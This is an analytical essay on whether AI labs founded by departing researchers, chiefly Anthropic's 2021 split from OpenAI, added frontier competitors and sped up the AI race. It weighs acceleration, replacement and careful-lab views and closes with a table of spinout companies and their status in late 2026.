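# Whether AI lab spinouts multiplied frontier competitors and sped up the race

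## Labs founded by people who left other labs

Several frontier AI companies were founded by people who left another frontier AI company. The best-known case is Anthropic, which a group from OpenAI started in 2021. Such founders have often said they left because their old employer was not careful enough with a technology that they think could do enormous harm. Sceptics, many of whom share the worry about harm, reply that a new company with the same skills and plans gives every other company one more rival to stay ahead of.

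A *spinout* is a new company whose founders left an established AI lab, called the *parent lab*, which neither owns nor backs the company. (Business writers also use the word for a division that a firm separates from itself while keeping a share of it.) A *frontier lab* is a company that trains general-purpose AI models at or close to the best current level. Because that level rises, a lab can stop being a frontier lab without getting worse. A *contender* is a lab whose models rivals treat as a threat to their own position, which may lead them to change their plans. Most contenders are frontier labs, but a lab can worry its rivals before it has released anything, and a lab with a good model but no customers may not worry them.

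*Racing* means developing or releasing faster, or with less safety work, than a lab would choose if it had no rivals. A lab without rivals might still hurry because chips have become cheaper or customers are waiting, so speed alone does not show that a lab is racing.

People who argue about spinouts often conflate two questions: whether the splits increased the number of contenders, and whether they sped up AI development. A split can do the first without doing the second. Suppose fifty researchers leave a lab of two hundred, and their new company gets money and chips that would otherwise have gone to the parent. There are now two contenders instead of one, but the field has the same people and chips as before and does some of the work twice. This is *relocation*, and it might even slow progress, though it could speed it up if the two companies then race each other. If the new company instead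 attracts investors who would never have funded the parent, or physicists who would have stayed in physics, the split has added resources to the field. This is *creation*, and it gives a direct reason to expect faster progress. The pace can also rise for reasons unrelated to any split, so the fact that AI moved very fast after 2021 is weak evidence about the effect of Anthropic's founding. Answering either question requires estimating the *counterfactual*, meaning what would have happened without the split.

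### OpenAI as a counterweight to Google

The chain of foundings starts with Google. Demis Hassabis and his partners founded DeepMind in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014, according to Tom's Hardware. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the startup accelerator Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that there was almost certainly no way to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a kind of Manhattan Project that might attract many of the fifty or so best researchers, with a nonprofit holding the technology for the world. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reproduces the exchange, which came to light through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI.

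Musk gave a more personal version in court in 2026. He testified that OpenAI exists because Larry Page, Google's co-founder, had called him a "speciesist" for caring more about humans than about AI, according to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*. He was suing the company and had an interest in making himself central to its founding. But the emails support his main point. In February 2016 he told Greg Brockman, another co-founder, that either they hired the best people in the world "or we will get whipped by Deepmind".

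None of this appeared in the public launch. On 11 December 2015 OpenAI (2015) announced a non-profit research company that had no need to earn a return and whose funders had committed $1 billion. Musk had asked for the $1 billion figure three weeks earlier because he thought $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending, and he promised to cover whatever the other donors did not.

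OpenAI's founders responded to one dominant lab by building a second. Anthropic's founders later started from a similar premise, that powerful AI is coming and what matters is who builds it and how. In January 2016, weeks after OpenAI's founding, Hassabis warned Musk in an email reproduced by Internal Tech Emails that OpenAI's approach might increase the risk to the world. In that email, he objected to OpenAI's plan to publish its work freely but not to the existence of another lab.

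Whether OpenAI is a spinout is debatable. Of its four leading figures, only Ilya Sutskever, the research director, had come from an AI lab. Fortune (2015) reported that he had been a research scientist at Google and that Brockman came from the payments company Stripe. Altman and Musk were outsiders with money and connections. However, the established labs badly wanted the researchers they recruited. Brockman's notes on pay record that DeepMind had offered John Schulman $250,000 a year, and that Facebook's AI lab had verbally offered Wojciech Zaremba about $1.25 million. On launch day, Altman warned that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to the whole team. The next day, OpenAI raised everyone's salary by $100,000 and asked for a personal promise to ignore rival bids.

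OpenAI seems to have relocated talent, since most of its people would probably have worked on advanced AI elsewhere. It seems closer to having created new funding, because Musk and the other donors would not otherwise have given their money to Google.

The answer to whether spinouts multiplied frontier competitors depends partly on whether OpenAI counts as one. If it does, both of the companies that lead the field in late 2026 trace back to departures from older labs. If it doesn't, the most important new entrant of the 2010s shows that rich outsiders can create a contender by funding one, without a walkout from an existing lab. This weakens the case against spinouts, because it suggests that rivals would have appeared anyway. OpenAI fits neither category well, and most of the argument rests on Anthropic, which is clearly a spinout.

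### Who left OpenAI, and when

Dario Amodei was working on AI at Google when OpenAI started. He turned down an invitation to join the founding team but joined the company in mid-2016. By the end of the decade he was directing research there, and his team had built GPT-2 and GPT-3, the text-generating models that led to ChatGPT. He and his collaborators had become convinced of the scaling hypothesis, which holds that a fairly simple learning algorithm improves at every kind of mental task when given more computation and data. Amodei recalled in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* that they had measured the trend on models that cost $1,000 or $10,000 to train and expected it to hold for models that cost billions.

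Scaling on that level takes far more money than donors give. In March 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit arm. At the 2026 trial, its lawyer argued that this was critical for buying computing power and paying top scientists enough to keep up with DeepMind, according to Daily Sabah's *Elon Musk implies OpenAI was his 'idea' as he stands historic trial*. Microsoft invested $1 billion later in 2019. OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in May 2020 and soon afterwards launched its first commercial product, paid access to its models.

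On 29 December 2020, OpenAI (2020) announced that Amodei, its vice president of research, was leaving with "a handful" of colleagues for a new project that would probably do less product development and more research. Altman said he looked forward to "a collaborative relationship" for years to come, and Amodei told his co-workers that everyone shared the same goal.

Commenters in an online thread from those weeks, *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*, used Twitter posts and LinkedIn profiles to list the others who had left. The list began with Jack Clark, who ran policy, and Chris Olah, who studied the inner workings of neural networks, then Tom Brown, Sam McCandlish, Tom Henighan and Ben Mann. Amodei's sister Daniela left in December, Nicholas Joseph in January and Amanda Askell in February. Paul Christiano, a leading researcher on alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend),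 quit separately at about the same time. One commenter wondered what alignment research was left at OpenAI. Another pointed out that Jan Leike had just arrived to lead it, though Leike himself moved to Anthropic in May 2024.

Sources disagree about how many people left OpenAI to found Anthropic, mostly because they count different things. AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021) reached eleven by adding at least nine colleagues to the two Amodei siblings. Guo, Ao and colleagues, in an investment firm's profile of the company titled *Anthropic*, counted Dario Amodei and 14 others who "eventually" followed, and named eight co-founders including him. The group was small by any of these counts, but it included OpenAI's head of research and several of the people behind its most important model.

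Anthropic launched publicly on 28 May 2021 with $124 million from investors. Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn led the round, which included Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Anthropic (2021) described itself as a safety and research company and said it would spend the money on computationally intensive research into large AI systems that are "steerable, interpretable, and robust". It therefore planned from the beginning to build large models as well as study them.

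### Why they left

On the day of the launch, the Financial Times reported that the split followed differences over OpenAI's direction after it took Microsoft's $1 billion. The article, *Rebel AI group raises record cash after machine learning schism* (Waters and Kruppa, 2021), cited two people familiar with the matter. The profile by Guo and colleagues adds that Clark and Olah were among those who feared "industrial capture".

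In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, from November 2024, Amodei denied that the group left because it disliked the Microsoft deal or commercialization. He had helped to commercialize GPT-3 himself. He said the disagreement was over how to go about it: whether the organization was cautious and honest, and whether safety was more than something it talked about because "it helps with recruiting".

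This contradicts the Financial Times less than it seems to. Waters and Kruppa reported a quarrel over direction that came after the deal, and Amodei conceded in the same interview that there had been a lot of discussion about exactly how to do the deal. His denial about commercialization is harder to accept in full, because he reportedly disagreed with OpenAI about how much of it there should be. According to Keach Hagey's 2026 investigation of the feud for the Wall Street Journal, also carried by the Greek newspaper To Vima, Amodei spent part of his last weeks at OpenAI on a long memo that divided AI companies into two groups. "Market" companies try to improve the world by selling products, while "public good" companies do safety research and deal with the technology's wider dangers and opportunities. He put OpenAI in the first group and described the ideal as 75% public good and 25% market.

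The founders' statements about why they left have also shifted. The 2020 farewell mentioned no quarrel. In a March 2022 conversation quoted in Andy Matuschak's notes, *Anthropic AI*, both Amodei siblings spoke of a "focused bet" on scaling together with safety, and of wanting an organization devoted to it from top to bottom. In 2025 Dario Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that OpenAI's leaders had not seemed to take the need for care seriously. In June 2026 he told Bloomberg Originals' *The Real Reason Anthropic's CEO Walked Away From Sam Altman* (2026) that the disagreements about safety were real but "that alone is not sufficient to leave", since people at Anthropic disagree with him too. He now gave dishonesty as his reason, saying he had come to feel that he could not trust the people in charge or believe their stated motives.

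Fortune (2025) reported that two other senior figures, Sutskever and the technology chief Mira Murati, also raised doubts about Altman's fitness to lead. Those doubts date from about 2023, so they show that other insiders later developed a distrust similar to Amodei's, but they do not prove what happened in 2020.

Hagey's account describes a long series of personal conflicts that the founders' statements leave out. In 2017 Musk, then OpenAI's main funder, asked for a spreadsheet of every employee's contributions, and between 10% and 20% of the staff of about 60 lost their jobs, including a future Anthropic co-founder. Amodei thought the firings were needlessly cruel. That autumn Brockman raised the idea of selling artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of the mental work people do) to the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council. Amodei considered a sale to Russia or China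 close to treason and thought about quitting. When Musk left in early 2018, Amodei agreed to stay on condition that Brockman and Sutskever would not be in charge. He then learned that Altman had told both men they could fire him if he did a bad job.

Later fights were about control and credit. Brockman wanted to work on the language models, but Dario Amodei wanted to keep him off the project, and Daniela Amodei, who was co-leading it, offered to step down rather than let him join. Dario felt that Altman played down his part in the lab's successes, and he was angry to be left out of a meeting with Barack Obama. In early 2020 Altman accused the siblings of organizing complaints about him to the board and cited another executive as his source. The siblings called the executive into the room, and she said she did not know what he was talking about. Altman then denied having said it, and the argument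 turned into shouting. In March the executives reviewed one another in writing, and Brockman accused Daniela of abusing her power. By the end of the year the group had decided to leave.

Hagey relied on unnamed sources: current and former employees of both companies, and people close to their leaders. By the spring of 2026 the companies were preparing rival share offerings, so almost everyone she spoke to had some reason to slant the story. But her account embarrasses both companies, which makes it hard to read as advocacy for either one.

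When Altman visited Amodei's house to ask him to stay, Amodei set two terms: he would report directly to the board, and he would not work with Brockman. Neither term concerned safety policy. The first would have freed him from reporting to a chief executive he did not trust, and the second from working with a man he could not get on with. This fits the explanation he gave in 2026 better than the one he gave in 2025. Most likely, the disputes over safety and commerce were real but a matter of degree, and distrust and personal hostility made them impossible to live with. Amodei may also remember the dispute more harshly because of the rivalry that followed. The cause matters for judging whether the split was avoidable, because compromise can settle a disagreement over policy but usually can't repair a collapse of trust.

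Many OpenAI employees who stayed took the exit as a rebuke of Altman's approach, according to *Anthropic vs. OpenAI*, a June 2026 Reuters report in Daily Sabah.

### From one departure to many

Later spinouts include Musk's xAI, Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence, Murati's Thinking Machines Lab, and two companies with founders from DeepMind, Inflection AI and Mistral AI. Semafor counts more than a dozen companies that former DeepMind researchers have founded since 2021.

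Anthropic has been the most successful of these labs. Although it was going to do less product development, it reported annualized revenue of $47 billion in May 2026 and passed OpenAI in both revenue and market value, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). OpenAI disputes the revenue comparison. Daily Sabah explains that Anthropic counts everything its customers pay, including the share that goes to Amazon and Google, whereas OpenAI counts only what remains after it has paid Microsoft. Anthropic has since become a public company. In November 2026 the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first among the models it compares and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, and in early December they remain the two strongest publicly available models.

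## Three views of what the splits did

People who accept this history disagree about what the splits did. On the *acceleration view*, the departures added a strong competitor, which made the rest of the industry move faster. On the *replacement view*, another company would have filled Anthropic's place, so the splits affected who was competing more than how fast the work went. Anthropic's leaders mostly defend the *careful-lab view*. They accept that they added a competitor but think the world is safer with Anthropic in it.

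### The acceleration view

Musk offers the most surprising support for this view, because he blames himself. In July 2026 he told Zanny Minton Beddoes, The Economist's editor-in-chief, that he had not meant to speed anything up by founding OpenAI, from which Anthropic then split, but that "my actions have really accelerated AI" (*The full-length interview with Elon Musk*, 2026). Two weeks earlier, he had conceded that he was "clearly wrong" about Anthropic and that nobody had released a model as good as its Mythos and Fable (Zimmermann, *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner*, 2026).

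Journalists have made the same causal claim. In the summary of *Can AI’s leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good* (2026), the Financial Times writer Madhumita Murgia blames the rift between OpenAI and Anthropic for a "race-like dynamic towards ever more powerful models". Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) says that without the two companies' rivalry, the boom in generative AI "might not have arrived so quickly".

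The full argument has four premises:

1. The split added a contender. Musk: "currently Anthropic is the leader in AI".
2. Rivals answered the new contender with speed. This is Murgia's "race-like dynamic".
3. Without the split, no equivalent contender would have appeared at about the same time. Musk says that if the founders had trusted Altman, "They would still be at OpenAI".
4. No benefit of the split made up for the lost time. In the words of Axios' *The death of AI idealism* (2026), the founding principles of both companies are "giving way to an arms race for market share".

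Few people now dispute the first premise. In September 2023, a Fortune headline, *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI*, already described Amodei as having left "to start a competitor".

The second premise is harder to establish than these statements suggest, because speed alone does not show that anyone is racing. Supporting it requires evidence that a rival brought forward a product or training run, or cut short a safety test, because of Anthropic. Musk is well placed to know about OpenAI's founding, but he had left its board almost three years before the 2020 walkout. He also runs a competing lab, and a jury had found in May that he sued OpenAI too late, as The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026) recounts. His confession seems to go against his own interest, but it also presents him as the origin of the whole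 boom.

Musk's remark about trust gives the third premise only half of what it needs. If he is right, Anthropic would not exist without the quarrel, but another company might have taken its place. Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* (2025) contains better support. One member of the departing group told her that the cost of training frontier models would keep rising, so "if we wanted to leave and do something, we're on a clock". If the door was closing in 2020, a group that started three years later might have found it shut. (Musk's own xAI did start later and got in, though with one of the world's richest men behind it.)

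The harshest critics on the fourth premise come from inside the AI safety community. Some of them regard Anthropic's founders as moderate accelerationists. They argue that the founders built GPT-2 and GPT-3 and published research showing everyone else that they should scale up, then started a company that competed on its models' capabilities, with a very long input window in 2023 and a model that could operate a computer in 2024. They also argue that the founders' safety work consisted largely of training that made models polite and usable, which any company would have done once customers and regulators complained. These critics grant that Anthropic has been less reckless than OpenAI but still consider it reckless.

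The first part of that case is about the researchers rather than the split, since GPT-3 came out of OpenAI while they still worked there. If they were exceptionally good at speeding up AI, their departure weakened OpenAI, then the leading lab, and may have slowed it down. A critic can hold Amodei responsible for GPT-3 and still think that the founding of Anthropic had little effect on the pace of AI development, or even delayed GPT-4 by some months, so the two charges need separate evidence.

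One reply to the acceleration view accepts the speed-up but denies that it did harm. Early OpenAI staff worried about a *hardware overhang*: if AI research goes slowly while chips keep improving, whoever eventually scales up can make a large jump at once, leaving no time for anyone to adapt. On this argument, it is safer to use the available chips early and advance in smaller steps. Altman made a version of it in his 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, and Paul Christiano has said that in hindsight the effect seems real. One objection is that labs that buy every chip on the market give manufacturers a reason to build new factories, so early scaling may use up the existing overhang but help create the next one. Someone can hold the acceleration view and still accept part of the overhang argument, but they must think that the harm of losing a year before AI becomes dangerous outweighs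 the benefit of a smoother path.

### The replacement view

After blaming himself, Musk concluded in the same answer to The Economist that "all roads lead to acceleration of AI", and that one could be sad about it or join the club. Taken strictly, this contradicts what he had just said, because if every choice led to the same result at the same time, his choices accelerated nothing. Both remarks can be true if every option open to him would have sped AI up to some degree. His choice would still matter, since some options may have sped it up more than others. People who call AI progress inevitable often overlook that an advance bound to happen eventually might not have happened by 2023.

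A serious version of the replacement view therefore has to be about timing as well as destination:

1. The methods were public. OpenAI's researchers had published their scaling laws and a long paper on GPT-3 before the group left.
2. The money was available. Investors who wanted a share of frontier AI would have found another team to back.
3. The people would have worked on frontier AI somewhere, at OpenAI or Google or in a different startup.
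4. So a competitor of similar strength would have appeared at about the same time, because, as Musk put it, nobody can "stop this incredible momentum".

Altman had held something like the fourth premise since his 2015 email to Musk, where he gave it as a reason to found OpenAI. Amodei holds it more cautiously. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023, when Anthropic employed 30 or 40 physicists, Dwarkesh Patel asked him whether the company was pulling people into AI who might later leave and start their own companies. Amodei replied that machine learning was fashionable, as finance had been twenty years earlier, and that nobody had created the physicists' interest. But he also said that by building frontier models "we're causing GPUs to exist" and bidding up prices at the margin. He concluded that "a lot of that would have happened anyway. Some of it wouldn't".

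Amodei was conceding that Anthropic did some relocation and some creation, and disputing only the proportions. In the same interview he called the release of ChatGPT "a starting gun" for Chinese companies "as well". He could be expected to point to an OpenAI product rather than to his own company, but Hao, who is critical of Anthropic, also treats ChatGPT's release as the decisive event. She reports that neither Google nor the Chinese companies put unlimited money into scaling until ChatGPT had shown there was a market. If ChatGPT set off the race, the 2021 split matters mainly insofar as it changed when ChatGPT came out or how OpenAI's rivals could respond.

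Hao's finding also weakens the replacement view, because it suggests that funding was not assured. Companies with plenty of talent and chips had read the same papers and still held back. Public methods may be necessary for a replacement to appear, but they were evidently not sufficient. The methods were also public partly because of choices the future founders had made. Amodei told Patel that he had shown his early essay on scaling, "The Big Blob of Compute", to only a few people, partly because he was inspired by the physicist Leo Szilard, who kept his idea for a nuclear chain reaction secret. His team then published the scaling laws in January 2020.

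"The competitors would have come anyway" can also mean two things. If another company would have come instead of Anthropic, the split left the number of contenders unchanged. If other companies would have come as well, as xAI and Mistral did, Anthropic still added one. A defender of the claim can plausibly reply that the seventh company in a race makes less difference than the second did, but that would make the effect small, not zero. The reply is also weaker for Anthropic than for latecomers, because Anthropic started in 2021, when the field had far fewer companies.

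China provides the replacement view's best example of a contender that did not come from a split at a San Francisco lab. Musk told The Economist that Kimi K3, a Chinese model released that month, was getting quite close to Anthropic's Fable, and that China would have a good chance of leading once its companies had enough chips. However, The News International reports that American officials have claimed Kimi's maker, Moonshot AI, stole technology from Anthropic, and that China rejects the charge. If the charge is true, Kimi is a poor example of a contender emerging independently, and instead shows how one strong lab can help its followers advance faster.

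### The careful-lab view

Anthropic's founders knew of concerns about racing before they left OpenAI, because Amodei had raised them himself. According to Kevin Roose's September 2026 account in The Atlantic, as summarised in Chinese by 龙 in *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事*, Amodei wrote to OpenAI's leaders in December 2017 that Brockman's idea of selling advanced AI to governments would worsen an arms race. OpenAI says it never considered selling such technology to any country. The account also says that during later negotiations with Microsoft, Amodei fought to protect a promise in OpenAI's charter to stop competing with a safer project and help it if one came along. He left to found a competitor three years after sending the email.

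The company's defence of that choice is in its *Core Views on AI Safety*, published in March 2023, and in what Amodei told Patel a few months later. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Powerful AI is coming whether or not careful people build it.
2. Safety research needs frontier models, because scaling and safety are "two snakes that are coiled with each other".
3. A lab at the frontier can change its rivals' behaviour. Part of the plan is "to make other organizations more like us".
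4. These gains outweigh the harm of adding a competitor. The trade-offs are "net positive, but have a lot in both directions".

Amodei's evidence for the second premise was his own experience at OpenAI. In 2018 he and his colleagues wrote papers on *debate*, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question so that a human judge can tell which is right, even on subjects the judge couldn't assess alone. The idea was simple but hard to test, because the models of the time could not argue coherently enough for a judge to follow. He concluded that inventing a safety method is a very small part of the work and that most of what matters comes from seeing it fail on a capable model. This supports giving safety researchers access to frontier models. It less clearly supports starting a new company, since the same researchers had that access at OpenAI, and outside researchers can sometimes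 get it by agreement with a lab.

Amodei calls the third premise the *race to the top*. A lab adopts a safety practice and makes it visible. Researchers who care about safety prefer to work there, and customers and journalists start asking other labs why they don't do the same. The others copy the practice to keep their staff and reputation, which removes the first lab's advantage, so it has to find something new. Competition then raises safety standards, much as it normally lowers prices. Amodei's example was interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. He said his company used it to attract recruits until other labs noticed what they lacked and began working on it, whether or not they had cared about it before. He has since made much the same argument about the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, a promise not to release models above certain levels of ability until it has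 strong enough safeguards.

He also said the mechanism works badly for cybersecurity. Good cybersecurity has to stay quiet, so a lab can't show it off, and outsiders mostly learn about it when it fails. A race to the top should therefore spread practices that are visible and easy to adopt, but probably not those that are hidden or delay a lab by months. Most of the measures that would matter in a dangerous race would cause such delays.

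*Core Views* also acknowledged the risk of speeding up AI progress, saying that Anthropic generally did not publish its capabilities work because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, kept it for research, and began offering Claude to the public only once the gap between it and the best public models had narrowed. A company does this only if it believes that its releases can make rivals hurry. So in 2023 Anthropic accepted the mechanism behind the acceleration view's second premise and said that it was trying not to trigger it. The policy made sense for a lab that was level with its rivals or behind them, but a leading lab can't wait for others to close the gap before each release without losing its lead.

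The value of the benefits depends on how hard the safety problem is. *Core Views* distinguished a world where making AI safe is fairly easy, one where it is difficult but possible, and one where it is close to impossible. When Patel asked Amodei for his probabilities, Amodei declined to give any, saying only that all three were likely enough to take seriously. If safety is easy, a careful lab adds little, because careless ones would manage too, and speed does little harm. If it is nearly impossible, a frontier lab's most useful contribution is to find that out and warn others, and every month of acceleration is a serious loss. The careful-lab view is strongest in the middle case. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reached a similar position in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (October 2026). He wrote that the company is great if its approaches can solve the problem, and that things look "rather grim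 for everyone" if they can't. He thought that a lab could be the best available option and still fall short of what was needed.

Defenders can also point out that in June 2026, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Anthropic became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. A warning from a company that would lose money by stopping may be more persuasive than one from a professor. The following month, several labs joined a plea for government help, and experts told Fortune (2026) that no lab would slow down alone because it would lose ground to less cautious rivals. By September, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), lab leaders were describing a race they couldn't safely slow on their own. Someone who holds the acceleration view will notice that each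 lab is one of the dangerous rivals the others cite, and that Anthropic is among those OpenAI has in mind when it says it can't slow down alone.

Some people add that rivals can inspect each other. Musk proposed to The Economist that labs give their competitors a week or two to test each new model, because competitors understand the technology and have every incentive to report a danger. Fortune (2026) noted in March that OpenAI and Anthropic had already done some of this, but questioned how long it would continue given their leaders' dislike of each other. This benefit requires several competent labs, but none of them has to be careful or to have begun as a spinout. Musk's example was Amazon, which he said alerted the White House to the cybersecurity risks of Anthropic's Mythos.

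### Can the arguments be combined?

Defenders of Anthropic often use the replacement view and the careful-lab view together. They say someone else would have built these models anyway, so it's better for careful people to build them. But replaceability applies to good effects as well as bad ones. If another company would have sped up the race just as much, perhaps it would also have done the interpretability research and written the safety policy.

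A little algebra shows what the combination needs. Let *H* be the harm that any additional contender does by speeding up the race, and *B* the good that a careful contender does compared with a careless one. Let *r* be the probability that without the split another contender would have taken Anthropic's place, and *s* the probability that this replacement would have been just as careful. Anthropic does its harm for certain, but a share *r* of it would have happened anyway. Its good would have happened anyway only if the replacement both appeared and was careful, which has probability *rs*. The net effect of the split is then

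(1 − *rs*)*B* − (1 − *r*)*H*.

Suppose first that carefulness is common, so that *s* is 1. The expression becomes (1 − *r*)(*B* − *H*). Replaceability then shrinks the whole effect but can't change whether it is good or bad. If Anthropic did more harm than good, the chance that someone else would have done the same only makes the net harm smaller.

If a replacement was likely but a careful one wasn't, say *r* = 0.8 and *s* = 0.25, Anthropic gets credit for 80% of its good effects and blame for only 20% of the harm. The split is then a net benefit even if *H* is almost four times as large as *B*. So the two views are compatible only if the founders' conduct was much rarer than their technical ability. That is a fairly demanding empirical claim, because the founders must not only have been sincere but also have behaved in ways that another well-funded team, under the same commercial pressure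 and watched by the same regulators, would not have.

(These numbers are only for illustration, and the formula assumes that a replacement would have come instead of Anthropic. If the other companies would have come as well, there is no discount on *H*, although *H* itself may be smaller in a crowded field.)

The critics have a corresponding problem. Those who call the founders accelerationists tend to assume that the speed-up depended on them, since no other company was ready to train on that scale, but that anyone would have done the safety work. Similarly, people who say that Anthropic's releases forced OpenAI and Google to hurry often say that its safety policies had no influence on them at all. But if rivals watch Anthropic closely enough to rush out a product in response, it should also be able to affect them in other ways, and critics who disagree owe an explanation.

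A reasonable explanation is that a rival earns money by copying a faster release but usually loses money by copying a safety rule. Customers can also see within a day that one model writes better code than another, whereas almost nobody outside a lab can tell whether its tests were thorough. Imitation could therefore easily favor speed much more than caution. If so, Amodei's remark about cybersecurity counts against the rest of his argument. This explanation can be tested. If it is right, rivals should have copied Anthropic's safety practices when those were cheap or good for recruiting, and dropped or diluted them when they got in the way of a launch.

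Anthropic's defenders face the same demand, because the race to the top works only if rivals respond to what Anthropic does. They cannot rely on that mechanism and also claim that rivals ignored its models. Amodei's image of safety and capability as coiled snakes further complicates their case. He told Patel that it is often hard to say whether training methods based on human feedback count as safety or as capability. If so, a rival that becomes "more like us" by adopting them also gets a more useful product.

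The acceleration view and the careful-lab view disagree only about the fourth premise, though their holders usually sound further apart. Someone can accept that the split added a contender, that rivals sped up because of it and that nobody would have replaced it, and still defend the founders if *B* is larger than *H*. Only the replacement view has to deny the third premise, and it can do so without taking a position on whether Anthropic is careful.

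### What the evidence has to settle

- **Which spinouts became contenders.** If only Anthropic did, the acceleration view is a claim about one company, and "spinouts" is a misleading plural.
- **Whether dividing a field makes it faster.** Another contender adds pressure, but fragmentation also spreads chips and people more thinly. If the second effect is larger, the acceleration view fails even where a split did create a contender.
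- **Whether rivals changed their plans because of a spinout.** Here dates and internal decisions count for more than anyone's general impression of a race. If there was no response, the acceleration view loses its second premise and the race to the top loses its mechanism.
- **What would have happened without the 2021 split.** The replacement view needs a contender of similar strength, at about the same time, that appeared instead of Anthropic and not alongside it.
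- **Whether the founders' conduct was unusual, and whether it spread.** A careful lab that behaves like its rivals once it leads them has no *B* to set against *H*. One whose costly practices others adopted, and kept when they became inconvenient, would be the best evidence that the founders were right to leave.

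## Which spinouts became frontier competitors

Companies seldom say which rivals worry them, so this section counts frontier competitors using a rule that outsiders can check. A spinout qualifies if, while it was still an independent company, it released a general-purpose model that outside testers rated equal to or close behind the best at the time. This rule excludes labs that have raised billions without releasing a strong model, and labs whose only evidence of competitive performance is their own test results. It could also miss a lab that alarmed its rivals before it released anything.

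The table covers ten well-known spinouts, plus OpenAI as the borderline case. For companies that have raised money many times, the figure is for one large round, so it is a lower bound on the total raised.

| Company | Parent lab | Year | Money raised | Best model against the frontier of its day | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (borderline) | Google, in part | 2015 | At least $40 billion (2025 round) | GPT-6 Astra, first on Epoch AI's index in September 2026 | Contender |
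| Anthropic | OpenAI | 2021 | At least $30 billion (February 2026 round) | Claude Fable 5.2, first on Artificial Analysis' index in November 2026 | Contender |
| Inflection AI | DeepMind | 2022 | About $1.5 billion | Inflection-2.5, slightly behind GPT-4 in March 2024 on the company's own tests | Founders and most staff left for Microsoft in 2024 |
| Mistral AI | DeepMind and Meta | 2023 | At least €1.7 billion (2025 round) | Mistral Large, second to GPT-4 in February 2024 on the company's own tests | Independent, behind the leaders |
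| xAI | OpenAI, DeepMind and Google | 2023 | At least $20 billion (January 2026 round) | Grok 4, first on Artificial Analysis' index in July 2025 | Part of SpaceX |
| Safe Superintelligence | OpenAI | 2024 | About $3 billion by 2025 | None near the frontier | Independent |
| Reflection AI | DeepMind | 2024 | About $2 billion by 2025 | None near the frontier | Independent |
| Thinking Machines Lab | OpenAI | 2025 | $2 billion, and seeking more | Inkling 2 Small, with no independent result near the top | Independent |
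| Ineffable Intelligence | DeepMind | 2026 | $1.1 billion | None near the frontier | Independent, narrower method |
| Mirendil | Anthropic | 2026 | Unconfirmed | None near the frontier | Independent, narrower aim |
| Discovery Loop | Google | 2026 | $1.2 billion | None near the frontier | Independent, narrower aim |

The most recent of these companies belong to a group that Kahn (2026) calls the "neolabs" in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*. They have raised very large sums on their founders' reputations. Ineffable, started by the DeepMind researcher David Silver, raised $1.1 billion in April 2026, in what Kahn describes as Europe's largest seed round ever. In December, Discovery Loop's chief executive announced in *Our Seed Round* (Dean, 2026) that the 43-person company had raised $1.2 billion, or about $28 million per person.

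Investors have valued Thinking Machines even more highly. The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions* reported that the company was discussing a valuation of at least $40 billion. A November brief, DoNews' *Thinking Machines Lab以400亿美元估值融资50亿美元*, added that earlier talks at a $50 billion valuation had collapsed and that the company now wanted to raise $5 billion. A language model generated the brief, so its details need some caution. Valuations like these reflect investors' hopes, and a rival lab may have no reason to worry yet.

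How many spinouts succeeded depends almost entirely on the rule:

| Rule | Spinouts that pass | Share of the ten | With OpenAI added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raised at least $1 billion | All except Mirendil | 9 of 10 | 10 of 11 |
| Released a model near the frontier, accepting the company's own tests | Anthropic, Inflection, Mistral, xAI | 4 of 10 | 5 of 11 |
| Released one while independent, accepting only outside tests | Anthropic, xAI | 2 of 10 | 3 of 11 |
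| Passes the previous rule and is still a separate contender in late 2026 | Anthropic | 1 of 10 | 2 of 11 |

Most of the companies that fail the stricter rules are still young. Anthropic needed about two years to offer a model to the public, and four of the ten companies started in 2025 or 2026. Of the six that started by 2024, two became contenders. But the list favors well-known companies, which raises the success rate. Kahn names several more neolabs, including Sakana AI and Recursive Superintelligence, and including them all would lower the rate.

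Two of the entries are also doubtful as spinouts. Alphabet, Google's parent company, invested in Discovery Loop, so a strict definition would exclude it for having its parent's backing. xAI hired its technical founders from several labs, but it depended on Musk, who was never a researcher at OpenAI. If xAI is better described as a new lab started by a wealthy founder, Anthropic is the only clear success.

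However, a low success rate is little comfort to people worried about racing. Even if nine out of ten spinouts fail, the tenth can still put pressure on everyone else. One spinout did become a contender, as the acceleration view requires.

### How spinouts stop competing

A promising lab can quickly stop being a frontier competitor, as Inflection did in March 2024. Microsoft hired two of its three founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, along with most of the staff, and reportedly paid $650 million, mainly to license its technology. In a *hire-and-license deal* like this, the large company gets the people and the right to use their work, the startup's investors get some money back, and the startup continues with few of the people who made it valuable. Such a deal can move a team within days, and the buyer may hope to avoid the scrutiny of a takeover. Britain's competition authority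 later decided that the Inflection deal amounted to a merger, but allowed it.

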